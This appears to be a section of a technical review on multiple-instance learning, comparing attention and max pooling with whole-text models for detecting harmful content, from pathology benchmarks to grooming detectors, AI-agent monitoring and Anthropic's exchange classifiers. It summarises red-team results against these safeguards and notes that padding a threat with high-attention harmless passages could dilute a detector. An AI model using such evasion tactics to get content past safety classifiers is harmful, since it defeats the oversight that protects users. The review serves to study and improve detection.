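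A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the messages leaves the document's score unchanged. Ilse and colleagues start from a theorem about scoring functions with this property. Any such function S of a bag can take the form

S = g(f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)),

for some function f of single items and some function g of their sum. They conclude that attention pooling could potentially model any order-independent rule.

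That conclusion overstates what attention pooling can do, because the sum in the theorem grows with the number of items, while attention weights always add up to one. A document that consists of one insult has the same pooled vector as a document that consists of the same insult three times. Attention pooling alone therefore cannot reproduce the rule of a forum that acts on the third rude remark, no matter how long the model is trained. Adding the number of spans as an input would help, but length itself could then become a sign of harm.

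Combinations of messages, such as a request for an address and a vow, pose a different problem because a weighted average of span scores cannot exceed the highest score. The same limit applies to pooling vectors instead of scores if a single linear layer follows, as it did in the networks from 2018.

A hidden layer between the pooled vector and the output removes this limit. Suppose the address request has the vector (1, 0) and the vow has (0, 1). With equal weights, the pooled vector (x, y) is (0.5, 0.5). With this layer, the model can compute 1 − |x − y|, which is 0 for either message alone and 1 for the even mixture. Current systems often include such a layer. *CellDX AI Autopilot* (Pchelnikov and Pchelnikov, 2026) describes a commercial pathology platform that places a hidden layer of 128 units after pooling by default.

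### Handwritten nines and stained tissue

In their first experiments, Ilse and colleagues used bags of handwritten digits. A bag was positive if it contained a 9, which is easy to mistake for a 4 or a 7. They varied the average bag size and the number of training bags, and measured AUC on 1,000 test bags.

| Pooling rule | 50 training bags of about 10 images | 50 bags of about 50 | 50 bags of about 100 | 500 bags of about 10 |
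|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest image score | 0.553 | 0.576 | 0.543 | 0.986 |
| Largest value in each vector entry | 0.713 | 0.872 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| Average vector | 0.695 | 0.841 | 0.959 | 0.984 |
| Attention pooling | 0.768 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

Attention pooling did better when there were few training bags, but it lost this advantage as the number of bags grew. With only 150 bags of about ten images each, using the highest image score as the bag's score gave a slightly better AUC than attention pooling (0.960 against 0.949). A developer with millions of labelled conversations may therefore gain less from attention pooling than a hospital with a few hundred slides.

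Larger bags made the digit task easier. Ilse and colleagues explain that every image in a negative bag is known not to be a 9, so a large negative bag supplies many reliable examples. The test also differs from a conversation that grows longer but contains only one threat, because a large bag of randomly chosen digits usually contains several 9s, and the positive share need not shrink as the bag grows.

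The tissue experiments were small by later standards. One used 100 images of colon tissue, each cut into patches centered on cell nuclei, with about 224 patches per image. An image was positive if it contained at least one cell of the type in which colon cancer begins. Attention pooling had an AUC of 0.968, compared with 0.940 for the average vector and 0.914 for the highest patch score. The other experiment used 58 images of breast tissue, with up to 672 patches each. The gated version of attention pooling and the average vector had nearly the same AUC (0.799 and 0.796). The gated version missed 27% of the cancers and the average vector missed 35%, but the gap was about as large as its statistical uncertainty.

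### How pathologists' slides reshaped the method

Later designs kept the weighted average and changed other parts of the model. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) presents CLAM, which addresses the shortage of labelled slides. CLAM uses gated attention pooling and adds a training task for single patches. In each slide, it provisionally labels the eight patches with the largest weights as positive and the eight with the smallest as negative, then trains a small classifier to separate the two groups. As in mi-SVM, the model's current estimates become training labels, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. Lu and colleagues chose a loss function that tolerates some wrong labels and gave the patch task 30% of the total loss.

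Lu and colleagues trained and tested CLAM on 899 lymph-node slides averaging 41,802 patches each. It reached an AUC of 0.953, and 0.934 on 133 slides from another hospital. With only a quarter of the training cases, its AUC on the outside slides was on average 30.1% higher than max pooling's. The comparison both changed the pooling rule and added the patch labels, so it does not show how much each contributed. They also mapped the weights in colour on each slide, but cautioned that a patch's weight is only relative to the other patches and that the maps do not outline tumours exactly.

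DSMIL, the design of Li and colleagues, ties the weights to a suspected witness. One stream scores each patch and keeps the highest score. The other stream measures how closely each patch resembles that top patch, m:

aᵢ = exp(qᵢ·qₘ) / [exp(q₁·qₘ) + … + exp(qₙ·qₘ)],

where qᵢ is a learned transformation of hᵢ. This stream pools the patches with these weights and scores the result, and the slide's final score is the average of the two streams. The maximum supplies a starting point, and similar patches add their evidence. If the top patch is a false alarm, however, the weights will favour other patches that resemble the mistake.

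DSMIL correctly classified 112 of the 129 lymph-node test slides, only three more than ordinary attention pooling and five more than max pooling. The choice of patch vectors mattered far more. Li and colleagues had trained their vector network on unlabelled patches from the slides, and DSMIL reached an AUC of 0.894 with those vectors. With vectors from a network trained on everyday photographs, it reached 0.541, barely better than guessing.

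In the designs described so far, a patch's vector contains no information about the rest of the slide. Pathologists compare regions with each other, and the network in *TransMIL* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2021) can do something similar. It uses self-attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted average of information from the others. Full self-attention on a slide of 8,800 patches would compare about 77 million ordered pairs, so the network uses an approximation whose computation grows in proportion to the number of patches. Another module arranges the patches in a square grid and mixes information between neighbours.

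TransMIL had an AUC of 0.931 on the lymph-node slides, against 0.876 for attention pooling and 0.881 for CLAM. Without the grid module, its AUC was only 0.842. But when Shao and colleagues shuffled the patches, performance fell by at most 0.9 percentage points, so most of the module's benefit seems to come from something other than the tissue's true layout. DSMIL scored only 0.818 in their comparison, which used vectors from a network trained on everyday photographs. Different papers' figures for the same design can differ by more than the improvements those papers report.

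ACMIL addresses the concentration of weight on a few patches. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, found that the ten most heavily weighted patches received more than 85% of the total weight in all three of their slide collections. In the lymph-node collection, 129 of the 155 tumour slides contained between 10 and 20,000 cancerous patches, so many cancerous patches received little weight. On healthy slides, the weight was concentrated on particular tissue such as fat, which is consistent with how training tends to move weight towards the safest-looking items in a negative bag.

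ACMIL has two remedies. It computes several sets of weights (five worked best) and penalizes similarity between them, so that different sets cover different kinds of tissue. During training, it also randomly sets some of the ten largest weights to zero and redistributes their weight among the remaining patches. This masking lowered the ten largest weights' share of the total on the lymph-node slides from 0.87 to 0.60. Removing all ten every time made the results worse because the network lost its best evidence.

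ACMIL raised the AUC on the lymph-node slides from 0.790 for ordinary attention pooling to 0.841, using vectors from a network trained on everyday photographs. With vectors from a network trained on pathology slides, it raised the AUC from 0.945 to 0.974. Max pooling scored 0.956 with the pathology vectors, more than ordinary attention pooling.

Whether concentrated weights are a fault depends on the purpose. A moderator deciding whether to ban a user may need only one clear threat, but someone who has to warn everyone the user threatened needs all of them. In *ReaMIL*, Jung, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a network to pick out small sets of patches, and about 8 of some 6,000 were enough for 90% confidence in the type of lung cancer. They call ordinary attention weights "a side effect of training", because the usual loss doesn't require the heavily weighted patches to be sufficient evidence.

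The more elaborate designs have not displaced ordinary attention pooling. *nnMIL* (Luo, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on 35 tasks and nearly 40,000 slides. On average over the eight diagnosis tasks, ordinary attention pooling came second, ahead of CLAM, DSMIL and TransMIL. The paper's own method came first, scoring 2.6% to 3.8% higher than ordinary attention pooling. It keeps a simple form of attention and mainly changes the training, drawing a fixed number of patches from each slide so that the network can learn from many slides at once. On survival prediction, DSMIL did better than ordinary attention pooling with at least one set of patch vectors. Pchelnikov and Pchelnikov report that attention pooling is the default on their platform and the option users choose most often.

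### Slides and transcripts

A whole-slide image resembles a long transcript. A typical slide yields between 500 and 50,000 patches, according to Pchelnikov and Pchelnikov, and a long transcript can contain that many tokens. Both usually have one label for the whole, and the positive part can be tiny. Zhang and colleagues counted 26 tumour slides in the lymph-node collection that presumably had fewer than ten cancerous patches each. With about 8,000 patches per slide, that is roughly one in a thousand.

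The analogy between slides and transcripts weakens when meaning depends on order. A patch of tumour is still tumour wherever it appears on the slide, and shuffling the patches reduced TransMIL's performance only slightly. In a conversation, "yes" can mean agreement with a joke or with a plan, depending on the message before it. A developer can capture some of this order information in the span vectors by taking them from a language model that has already processed the earlier messages, though the pooling step would still ignore order.

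Documents can quote harmful language, a complication that doesn't arise with tumours on pathology slides. Ordinary attention pooling computes each span's raw score from that span's vector alone. If a document contains a threat and the next sentence attributes it to a defendant, the network cannot use that attribution to lower the threat's raw score unless the vectors already include context.

Another difference from tissue diagnosis is that people who write threats can try to avoid detection by using code words, spreading a plan over many messages or surrounding it with harmless text. Attention pooling is vulnerable in a way that keeping the highest span score is not. The network computes a span's weight separately from its evidence of harm, so a harmless passage can have a large raw attention score. Someone who discovered such passages could paste in a few and draw weight away from a threat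 with much less padding than ordinary text would require.

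## The case for judging the whole text at once

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to hit a rival and then whether to walk away. In one conversation the chatbot answers no and then yes, and in another it answers yes and then no. Both conversations contain the same four messages, but only the second is harmful. If a classifier processes each message separately, any pooling rule that ignores order, including max pooling and attention pooling, will give the two conversations the same score. More training data can't fix this, because the two bags are identical.

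Giving the entire text to one model, in order, avoids the problem. A pooling method computes

P = pool(f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ)),

where f takes one span xᵢ at a time. A whole-text model computes

P = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

and F can use any relation between the spans. This matters because surrounding text can make an innocent span harmful, make an alarming span innocent, or turn several innocent spans into a harmful whole.

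### Replies that depend on the message before

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, built a data set called DiaSafety around replies that look harmless alone. For example, "I think so" becomes harmful as an answer to a racist generalisation. The data set contains about 11,500 message-reply pairs, mostly from Reddit. Annotators checked that each reply was safe when read on its own.

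The team then trained classifiers with and without that message, using RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The classifiers labeled each reply as safe or as one of five kinds of harm.

| Kind of reply | F1 with the preceding message | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Offends the user | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Ignores a risk to the user's health | 77.2 | 59.2 |
| Gives unqualified medical advice | 94.5 | 90.9 |
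| Agrees with a toxic message | 94.5 | 80.9 |
| Expresses a biased opinion | 66.0 | 48.6 |
| Average | 84.0 | 70.6 |

An average of 70.6 without context is surprisingly high for replies that people found harmless on their own. The labels probably explain part of this. The team labelled replies to toxic messages using a program that recognises agreement, so a phrase such as "I agree" partly reveals the label. On replies without such clues, the gap between scores with and without context could be wider.

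Existing moderation tools did much worse. Google's Perspective API had an F1 of 11.5 on harmful replies without context, compared with 48.1 for random guessing. Adding the preceding message raised its F1 on harmful replies to 57.7 but lowered its F1 on safe replies from 70.2 to 58.8. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to toxic language in the preceding messages, so it doesn't show that the tool interpreted the replies any better.

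DiaSafety cannot show how common such replies are, because the team selected its harmful examples for their dependence on context. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two groups of annotators, one of which also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%.

That percentage is small because most comments were harmless. The annotators who saw context called 16 comments toxic, 9 of which had seemed acceptable to the group without it. The group without context called 11 comments toxic, 4 of which seemed acceptable to the annotators who had it. In one comment that seemed hateful on its own, an editor was asking what another editor had meant by a remark about a flame on a pride emblem. Some of the 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement, since each group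 had only three annotators per comment.

Despite this, classifiers that also received the previous comment did no better in a larger experiment with 20,000 comments. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), explains that comments whose meaning depends on context were too rare to affect the average score. A developer who tests on a typical sample could conclude that context is useless, even if the detector still misclassifies the comments that depend on it.

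### Suggestive writing

Novelists can get sexual scenes past an automatic filter by using euphemisms. Song, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence Aware Neural Pornographic Text Identification for Child Protection*, studied such passages on Chinese reading platforms, where one writer used "jade peak" for a breast. They criticise earlier multiple-instance models, including Angelidis and Lapata's model for reviews, for encoding each sentence independently.

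Their own model still treats a paragraph as a bag and is trained only on paragraph labels. One network turns each sentence into a vector, and a second network processes these vectors in both directions so that each one also reflects the surrounding sentences. The model then considers its provisional labels for the two sentences on either side, because explicit sentences tend to cluster. Finally, it scores every sentence and averages the scores with learned weights.

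On paragraphs from one platform, this model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for each class) of 88.25, against 85.10 for the model that encodes sentences independently. It also scored higher at picking out the explicit sentences, with 86.12 against 81.63. The advantage on sentences was about 3 points in the shorter half of the paragraphs and almost 7 in the longer half.

These results support reading sentences in context, but not abandoning spans. A network that processed each paragraph as one sequence of words scored 84.38, slightly less than the model that treated sentences as independent. It was an older kind of network that tends to lose information over long passages, so a modern language model might do better.

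Context also cannot replace missing knowledge. A reader who has never seen the phrase "jade peak" may not understand it even after reading the whole chapter. Song and colleagues used a program to compile a list of suggestive words from the labelled paragraphs, and adding the list raised macro-F1 from 88.25 to 89.70. All the methods they compared on sample sentences still missed a joke that relied on an innocent family term and a measurement.

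### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Adults who groom children online often begin with ordinary talk. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes a progression from exchanging personal information to introducing sexual topics and then seeking physical contact. An early question about the child's family may be part of the grooming, but the same question appears in many friendly chats.

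Their detector judges each turn together with up to 50 earlier ones and raises an alert at the first turn it considers dangerous. They trained one version by copying each chat's label to all its turns, and another with human labels that marked only the sexual and approach stages as dangerous. Both versions raised an alert in every grooming chat, but an alert in these chats counted as correct only if it came at a dangerous turn. Only 0.1% of the first version's alerts were correct, compared with 20.2% of the second's. Further training that rewarded early, accurate alerts raised the figure to 47.5%, but the detector then missed 1.7% of grooming chats.

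The test has a serious weakness. Its grooming chats averaged 2,050 turns and its ordinary chats averaged 36, so a rule that flagged all very long chats might also have done well.

The gaming platform Roblox (2025) looks for grooming in bags of messages. Its Sentinel system compares each chat message with two collections, one of ordinary messages and one from confirmed cases of child endangerment. "Where are you from?" resembles the second collection, but only a continuing pattern of such messages triggers a human review. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools, describes the method as accumulating weak signals over a rolling window of a user's recent messages.

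Roblox does not average the scores, because harmless chat would hide the rare signals. It measures their skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. The standard formula is

skewness = [(p₁ − m)³ + (p₂ − m)³ + … + (pₙ − m)³] / (ns³),

where m is the mean of the scores and s their standard deviation. If five messages out of a hundred score 1 and the others 0, the skewness is 4.1. With only one such message it is 9.8. Skewness therefore resists dilution, but it cannot by itself make a pattern count for more than a single odd message, and the system must need some further condition for that.

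Sentinel helped Roblox's staff submit about 1,200 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025. These reports show that a bag method can find harm that accumulates if it replaces the one-harmful-span rule. The number of reports does not show how many cases Sentinel missed.

Whether a private message is harassment also depends on history, such as an earlier quarrel or a running joke. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) used Instagram messages donated by 26 teenagers. A language model given the 50 preceding messages found 24 of 40 harassing messages and raised 109 false alarms. A standard toxicity classifier, judging each message alone, found 13 and raised 135 false alarms.

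It is hard to tell how much of this difference came from context. The language model was far larger than the toxicity classifier, and the researchers revised its instructions dozens of times using results on the same labelled messages. They also ran the classifier on entire conversations, where it did substantially worse than on single messages. The human labels were uncertain too. Two annotators agreed on 97.2% of messages, mostly because nearly all were harmless, but their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.112, where 1 is perfect.

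### Harm visible only across many interactions

A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from someone running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why Anthropic needed more than classifiers when its model Claude began to operate computers. A classifier reduces each interaction to a number. Thousands of clicks might all receive a low score, and no rule for pooling those scores would reveal that every click landed on the same advertisement.

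Their method, hierarchical summarisation, has two main steps:

1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. The summary covers the user's intent and any effects in the real world.
2. A language model then receives up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions for a human reviewer to check.

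The method still divides the material into spans. It passes a paragraph of text from each span to the final judgement instead of a score, so details that seemed irrelevant in one interaction can matter later. The monitor also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned.

Anthropic's staff rated 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. These ratings cover the first step and do not measure how many harmful users the full system missed. Anthropic uses the method alongside its classifiers. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested hierarchical summarisation and other ways to monitor such agents, and found that the task remained difficult.

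OpenAI uses a related idea for conversations about suicide and violence. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, other training improved the rate by 50% and 16%, respectively. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how often ChatGPT still responds badly. They also measure ChatGPT's replies, which can improve even if no detector labels the conversation correctly.

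### Reading a response together with its prompt

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares separate and joint judgement in systems that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. Separate checks like these can miss harm that is spread over pieces that each look harmless. The newer system used an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing.

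Anthropic paid people to attack both systems. An attack counted as a serious failure if it obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each graded on a rubric as at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The older system had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, or 0.01871 per thousand. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, or 0.00885 per thousand, and cost about 50% more to run. At the thresholds used, each system would refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.

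The result favours joint judgement, but it rests on only two failures. At the older system's rate, 226,000 independent queries would produce about four failures on average, and two or fewer roughly one time in five. The exchange classifier used a larger model to check responses than the older system did, so context may not account for the whole difference. The two systems also protected different versions of Claude, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

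A later system avoided the extra computation. It used a small exchange classifier to screen all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one. Its failure rate was almost the same, at 0.00878 per thousand queries, and it used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

### How much context spans can recover

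Supporters of pooling can reply that spans can be longer and include context. If each span consists of a question and its answer, the two conversations about hitting a rival no longer contain the same spans. Overlapping windows can also put other nearby messages in the same span. But a window of 50 messages covers only 2.4% of a grooming chat with 2,050 turns, and two related messages 300 turns apart never appear in the same window.

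A more powerful version of the reply is to score each span after the model has processed everything before it:

pᵢ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ), with P = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

This method scores each turn together with the text before it, then takes the maximum score. The last score can depend on the entire text, so in principle the method can flag any text that a whole-text model would flag. A "yes" gets a high score after the question about hitting someone and a low one after the question about walking away. The grooming detector by An and colleagues works in much this way, but uses at most 50 earlier turns. It raises an alert at the first dangerous turn, which amounts to taking a maximum. An exchange classifier that stops a response once its score crosses a threshold also, in effect, takes a maximum.

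Scoring in this order preserves part of the protection against padding. Text added at the end cannot change earlier scores, so it cannot lower the maximum, although text added at the beginning can. For the same reason, later text cannot correct a high score given to a harmless passage. If a news report names the defendant before quoting a threat, the model can recognise the threat as a quotation when scoring it. If the attribution comes afterwards, the model has already given the threat a high score. A model that judges the finished text can use the attribution in either position, though a false attribution in either position can also mislead it.

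A model given more text also won't necessarily use it well. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a small guardrail model whose F1 was 85.24 on single prompts but 9.83 on complete records of an AI agent's actions. They then rewrote 1,000 safety cases as conversations and agent records, and trained the model on these alongside the original prompts and responses. Its F1 on agent records rose to 66.40, while its average F1 on single prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points. The retrained model combines both approaches by taking an attention-weighted average of token vectors that a language model has computed in context.

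Added context can make an existing bias worse. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared Claude Haiku 5.5's labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. Deeper replies address people more often, so discussions appeared to grow more toxic with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but slightly less toxic according to the human labels. Among replies, this false increase was 1.29 percentage points per level when Haiku saw each comment alone, and 1.59 when it also saw the comment being answered. The human raters had seen each comment alone, so a few of the additional flags may be correct judgements that required context.

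## Can harmful spans be learned from document labels alone?

A detector trained only on reports and bans has to infer which messages are harmful. If it infers correctly, it can point a moderator to the offending passage or stop a chatbot's response partway through. But it can also classify conversations well by relying on something that merely tends to accompany harm.

Developers can now avoid this problem by having language models label the spans. Document labels are then worth using only if they cost less, contain fewer errors or capture harms that the language model doesn't recognise.

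### Why independence matters

Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, showed that document labels can be enough when spans are independent. Their argument turns the task into ordinary classification with some wrong labels. Take one span at random from each document and give it the document's label. A harmful span always gets the correct label, because any document that contains it is harmful. A harmless span gets the wrong label if any other span in its document is harmful. Suppose each span is an independent draw with probability q of being harmful. In a document of n spans, a harmless span then gets the wrong label with probability

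η = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

This error rate is the same for every harmless span, and many learning methods can tolerate such errors if they have enough data. Longer documents require more data. If 1% of spans are harmful, η is about 4% for documents of five spans and 86% for documents of 200. At 1,000 spans, almost every document is harmful, so the labels barely separate harmful spans from harmless ones.

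Conversations violate the independence assumption because their messages share authors and topics and respond to one another. Someone who receives threats may write "please leave me alone", a harmless message that appears mostly in harmful conversations and so gets the wrong label far more often than "good morning" does. Under the one-harmful-span rule, a single correctly labelled safe conversation containing the message would prove it harmless. If the training data contain no such conversation, a model can flag the message along with the threats and still label every training document correctly. Neither more documents of the same kind nor a different pooling rule would reveal the mistake.

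Dependence also makes the computation harder. Auer, Long and Srinivasan (1997) showed in *Approximating Hyper-rectangles* that if the items in a bag can depend on each other in any way, learning the kind of box that Dietterich and colleagues fitted to musk molecules is as hard as learning arbitrary rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", for which nobody had an efficient general method. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) proved in *On Multiple-Instance Learning of Halfspaces* that finding a linear classifier, like those in mi-SVM, that fits every bag label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is efficient in all cases. These results describe the worst case, and real text may be much easier, but they help explain why people use methods that only make a good guess at the witnesses.

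The amount of data needed is less discouraging. Sabato and Tishby (2012), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, showed that it grows only about logarithmically with bag size, even when items are dependent. A short calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Let d be the VC dimension of the span classifiers, which is the largest number of spans that they can label in every possible way. In m documents of n spans each, a standard bound limits them to (emn/d)ᵈ different labellings of the spans, where e is about 2.718. Each labelling of the spans determines the document labels. If the classifiers can produce all 2ᵐ possible document labellings, then

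2ᵐ ≤ (emn/d)ᵈ, and therefore m ≤ d log₂(emn/d).

The largest m that satisfies this inequality limits how many labelled documents a learner needs. This m only about doubles when documents grow from 10 spans to 1,000.

However, this guarantee covers only document labels, so a model that flags the plea can still satisfy it. Accurate span labels require something more, such as safe documents containing the harmless text that usually surrounds harm.

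### Offensive posts on Twitter

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test on harmful text, measuring performance on both bags and single posts. Their OLID-bags collection groups posts by topic and uses existing human labels. Their MINOR collection contains posts with replies. Its training labels came from a classifier trained on the OLID-bags posts, while three annotators labelled each post in its test set.

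All the methods used BERT, a language model from 2018. The table shows macro-F1 in percent. Every method except the last learned only from bag labels.

| Method | OLID-bags, bags | OLID-bags, posts | MINOR, bags | MINOR, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts joined into one text | 74.6 | 77.6 | 91.2 | 81.7 |
| Average post score | 66.6 | 64.3 | 89.9 | 80.6 |
| Highest post score | 75.5 | 77.5 | 91.7 | 82.0 |
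| Attention over post vectors | 76.8 | 77.2 | 92.8 | 81.7 |
| Attention over post scores | 75.8 | 78.4 | 92.4 | 82.6 |
| Mutual attention | 77.9 | 79.2 | 94.1 | 83.2 |
| Training on post labels | 77.0 | 80.1 | 94.4 | 84.5 |

Liu and colleagues' mutual attention method comes within 0.9 points of full supervision on single posts in OLID-bags and within 1.3 points in MINOR. It derives each post's weight from that post's offensiveness score, so the highest-scoring post gets the most weight. It then moves the post scores towards the bag's score. This reduces contradictions, such as when the model classifies a bag as harmless but flags a post inside it. Contradictions affected 7.9% of bags under an earlier attention method and 3.0% under mutual attention.

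Pooling vectors tended to work better for bags and pooling scores for posts, although most of these differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Averaging post scores clearly did worst on OLID-bags, because it raises the score of every post in an offensive bag, including the harmless ones.

These results show that a model can learn to recognise offensive posts from bag labels under favourable conditions. The bags were small, offensive posts made up a large part of each positive bag, and the bag labels followed the one-harmful-span rule exactly. Data labelled through reports and bans meets none of these conditions. Bag classification also transferred less well than post classification. When Liu and colleagues tested on MINOR, training on OLID-bags instead of MINOR lowered F1 by 9.8 points on bags and 3.5 points on posts.

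Liu and colleagues suggest that bag labels may be less prone to error than post labels. The classifier that labelled the MINOR dataset got 19.2% of test posts wrong but only 12.1% of bags, because recognising one offensive post is enough to label an offensive bag correctly. The advantage reverses for safe bags as they get longer. If a labelling model wrongly flags 2% of harmless spans, independently of each other, it will mislabel about 8% of safe bags of four spans and 98% of safe bags of 200. The bags in MINOR's test set averaged fewer than four posts.

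### Songs, long files and stories

Songs are longer than these bags, and a misogynistic song may contain only a few misogynistic lines. In *DSVS at MiSonGyny 2025*, Damián-Sandoval and Vázquez-Santana trained a detector on 2,104 Spanish song lyrics, 642 of them labelled misogynistic. They used attention pooling on top of a language model trained on Spanish social media posts, and compared three ways of dividing a song. In cross-validation, F1 was 63.7% with single lines, 75.0% with blocks of four lines and 78.1% with overlapping blocks of four lines.

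The wider blocks probably help because a line of lyrics often depends on its neighbours. But the paper treats the single-line version as a baseline and doesn't say clearly whether it used the same pooling, so some of the improvement may have another cause. Overlap was also less useful in a second task, classifying the type of misogyny, where separate blocks averaged 47.7% and overlapping ones 45.3%. Nobody had labelled the individual lines, so the study cannot show whether the detector found the misogynistic ones.

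*LaFiCMIL* (Sun, Pian and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach to dependence between spans. It divides each document into chunks of 512 tokens, turns each chunk into a vector with BERT, and adds one vector to represent the whole document. A self-attention layer lets these vectors exchange information, much as TransMIL does for patches of tissue. The final classification uses only the document vector.

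One task was to name the genres of books from long documents made by pairing their summaries. LaFiCMIL had an F1 of 63.0%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary attention pooling and 52.2% for BERT given only the first chunk. Most of the gain therefore came from using the whole document, and a smaller part from relating the chunks to each other. On long news articles from a dataset about extreme political bias, LaFiCMIL's accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 87.5% for ordinary attention pooling. The difference is fewer than five articles, because the entire test set had only 65.

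The method can process nearly 20,000 tokens on one graphics processor with 32 GB of memory, and it takes less than twice as long to train as BERT. However, none of its seven data sets concerns harmful text, and none has labels for chunks. Self-attention could also make harmful chunks harder to locate, because it adds information from other chunks to each chunk's vector.

Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, tested longer texts at both levels. Their method divides a text into overlapping windows, usually of 256 tokens, and keeps the highest score for each label. Training a network this way normally requires a lot of memory, because the computer stores intermediate results for every window. MIL-BERT avoids this with two passes:

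1. The network scores all windows without storing intermediate results, and keeps the top-scoring window for each label.
2. It processes only the chosen windows again, this time storing what it needs for training.

Backpropagating through only the chosen windows gives the same gradients as using all of them, because under max pooling the other windows have a gradient of zero. Computing time still grows with the length of the text, but memory depends only on the number of chosen windows. Cadigan and colleagues trained on collections of up to 882,343 tokens.

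One of their tasks was to predict trigger warnings, which writers attach to stories to alert readers to distressing content such as abduction or racism. These are natural document labels like those platforms already hold. The stories averaged 3,370 tokens, the longest had more than 100,000, and there were 32 kinds of warning. MIL-BERT had a macro-F1 of 37.0%, slightly above the 35.2% of an earlier system described in *ARC-NLP at PAN 2023* (Sahin, Kucukkaya and Toraman, 2023). Micro-F1, which counts all decisions together and so gives common warnings more weight, was 75% for MIL-BERT and 74% for the earlier system.

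Cadigan and colleagues then applied the trained model to separate passages that people had labelled for seven of the warnings. It was right 70.9% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for a classifier trained on labelled passages and 74.7% for Mixtral 8x7B, a general language model released in 2023. Training on story labels therefore worked about as well as training the classifier on passage labels. But the test was easier than finding a passage in a story, because researchers had selected the passages by searching for likely trigger words. Cadigan and colleagues also did not check whether any of the passages came from stories in the training data.

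Their experiment on political bias had a very different outcome. Each bag held articles from one news source and was labelled left, centre or right. MIL-BERT had a macro-F1 of 87% on sources but only 39% on single articles. Its mean error on articles was 0.69, counting a confusion between neighbouring classes as 1 and between left and right as 2. Answering "centre" every time would give 0.67 if the three classes were equally common. A system trained on article labels had a mean error of 0.27.

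Cadigan and colleagues describe the article classifications as accurate, but these figures suggest that the model learned little about the bias of individual articles. This is probably because excerpts from one source share topics and repeated text, so a model can identify the source without recognising what makes an article biased. The one-harmful-span rule also fits poorly, since a left-leaning newspaper can publish neutral articles and a centrist one can publish a partisan column. An account ban is more like the label on a news source than like a trigger warning. A model trained on bans may learn to recognise the habits of banned users and flag their harmless messages too.

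### Tokens of a response as the bag

Two studies from 2026 treat a language model's response as the bag and its tokens as the items. They represent each token by a vector from the model's internal activations. Each vector also reflects the text before its token, so the tokens in these bags are far from independent.

*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) used this approach to detect unsafe responses from two models that accept both images and text. Five language models labeled each response by majority vote. The detector, OutGuard, uses gated attention pooling with two additions to the training loss. One rewards the network for concentrating its weight on few tokens, and the other makes the most heavily weighted tokens resemble each other and differ from the rest. Li and Zhan call the combination multi-instance contrastive learning (MICL).

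The OutGuard data help with the problem of dependence because refusals and warnings count as safe even when they answer a dangerous request. Words common to refusals and harmful answers therefore appear in safe bags too, so the detector cannot treat them as signs of harm. On responses from LLaVA 1.6, the older of the two models, OutGuard missed 5.5% of unsafe responses and flagged 7.5% of safe ones. A competing detector retrained on the same labels missed 9.5% and flagged 11.2%.

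OutGuard was less reliable on unfamiliar data, where it flagged 21% of safe responses from LLaVA and 26% from the newer Qwen 3.5. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the rates were 58% and 63%. These false-alarm rates are consistent with a detector that still depends partly on alarming vocabulary.

Li and Zhan did not test whether the heavily weighted tokens are the harmful ones. The contrastive term cannot guarantee that they are, because it starts from the network's own ranking of the tokens. If the network has put most weight on a polite opening that is common in unsafe responses, the term reinforces that weighting. CLAM's patch labels have the same weakness.

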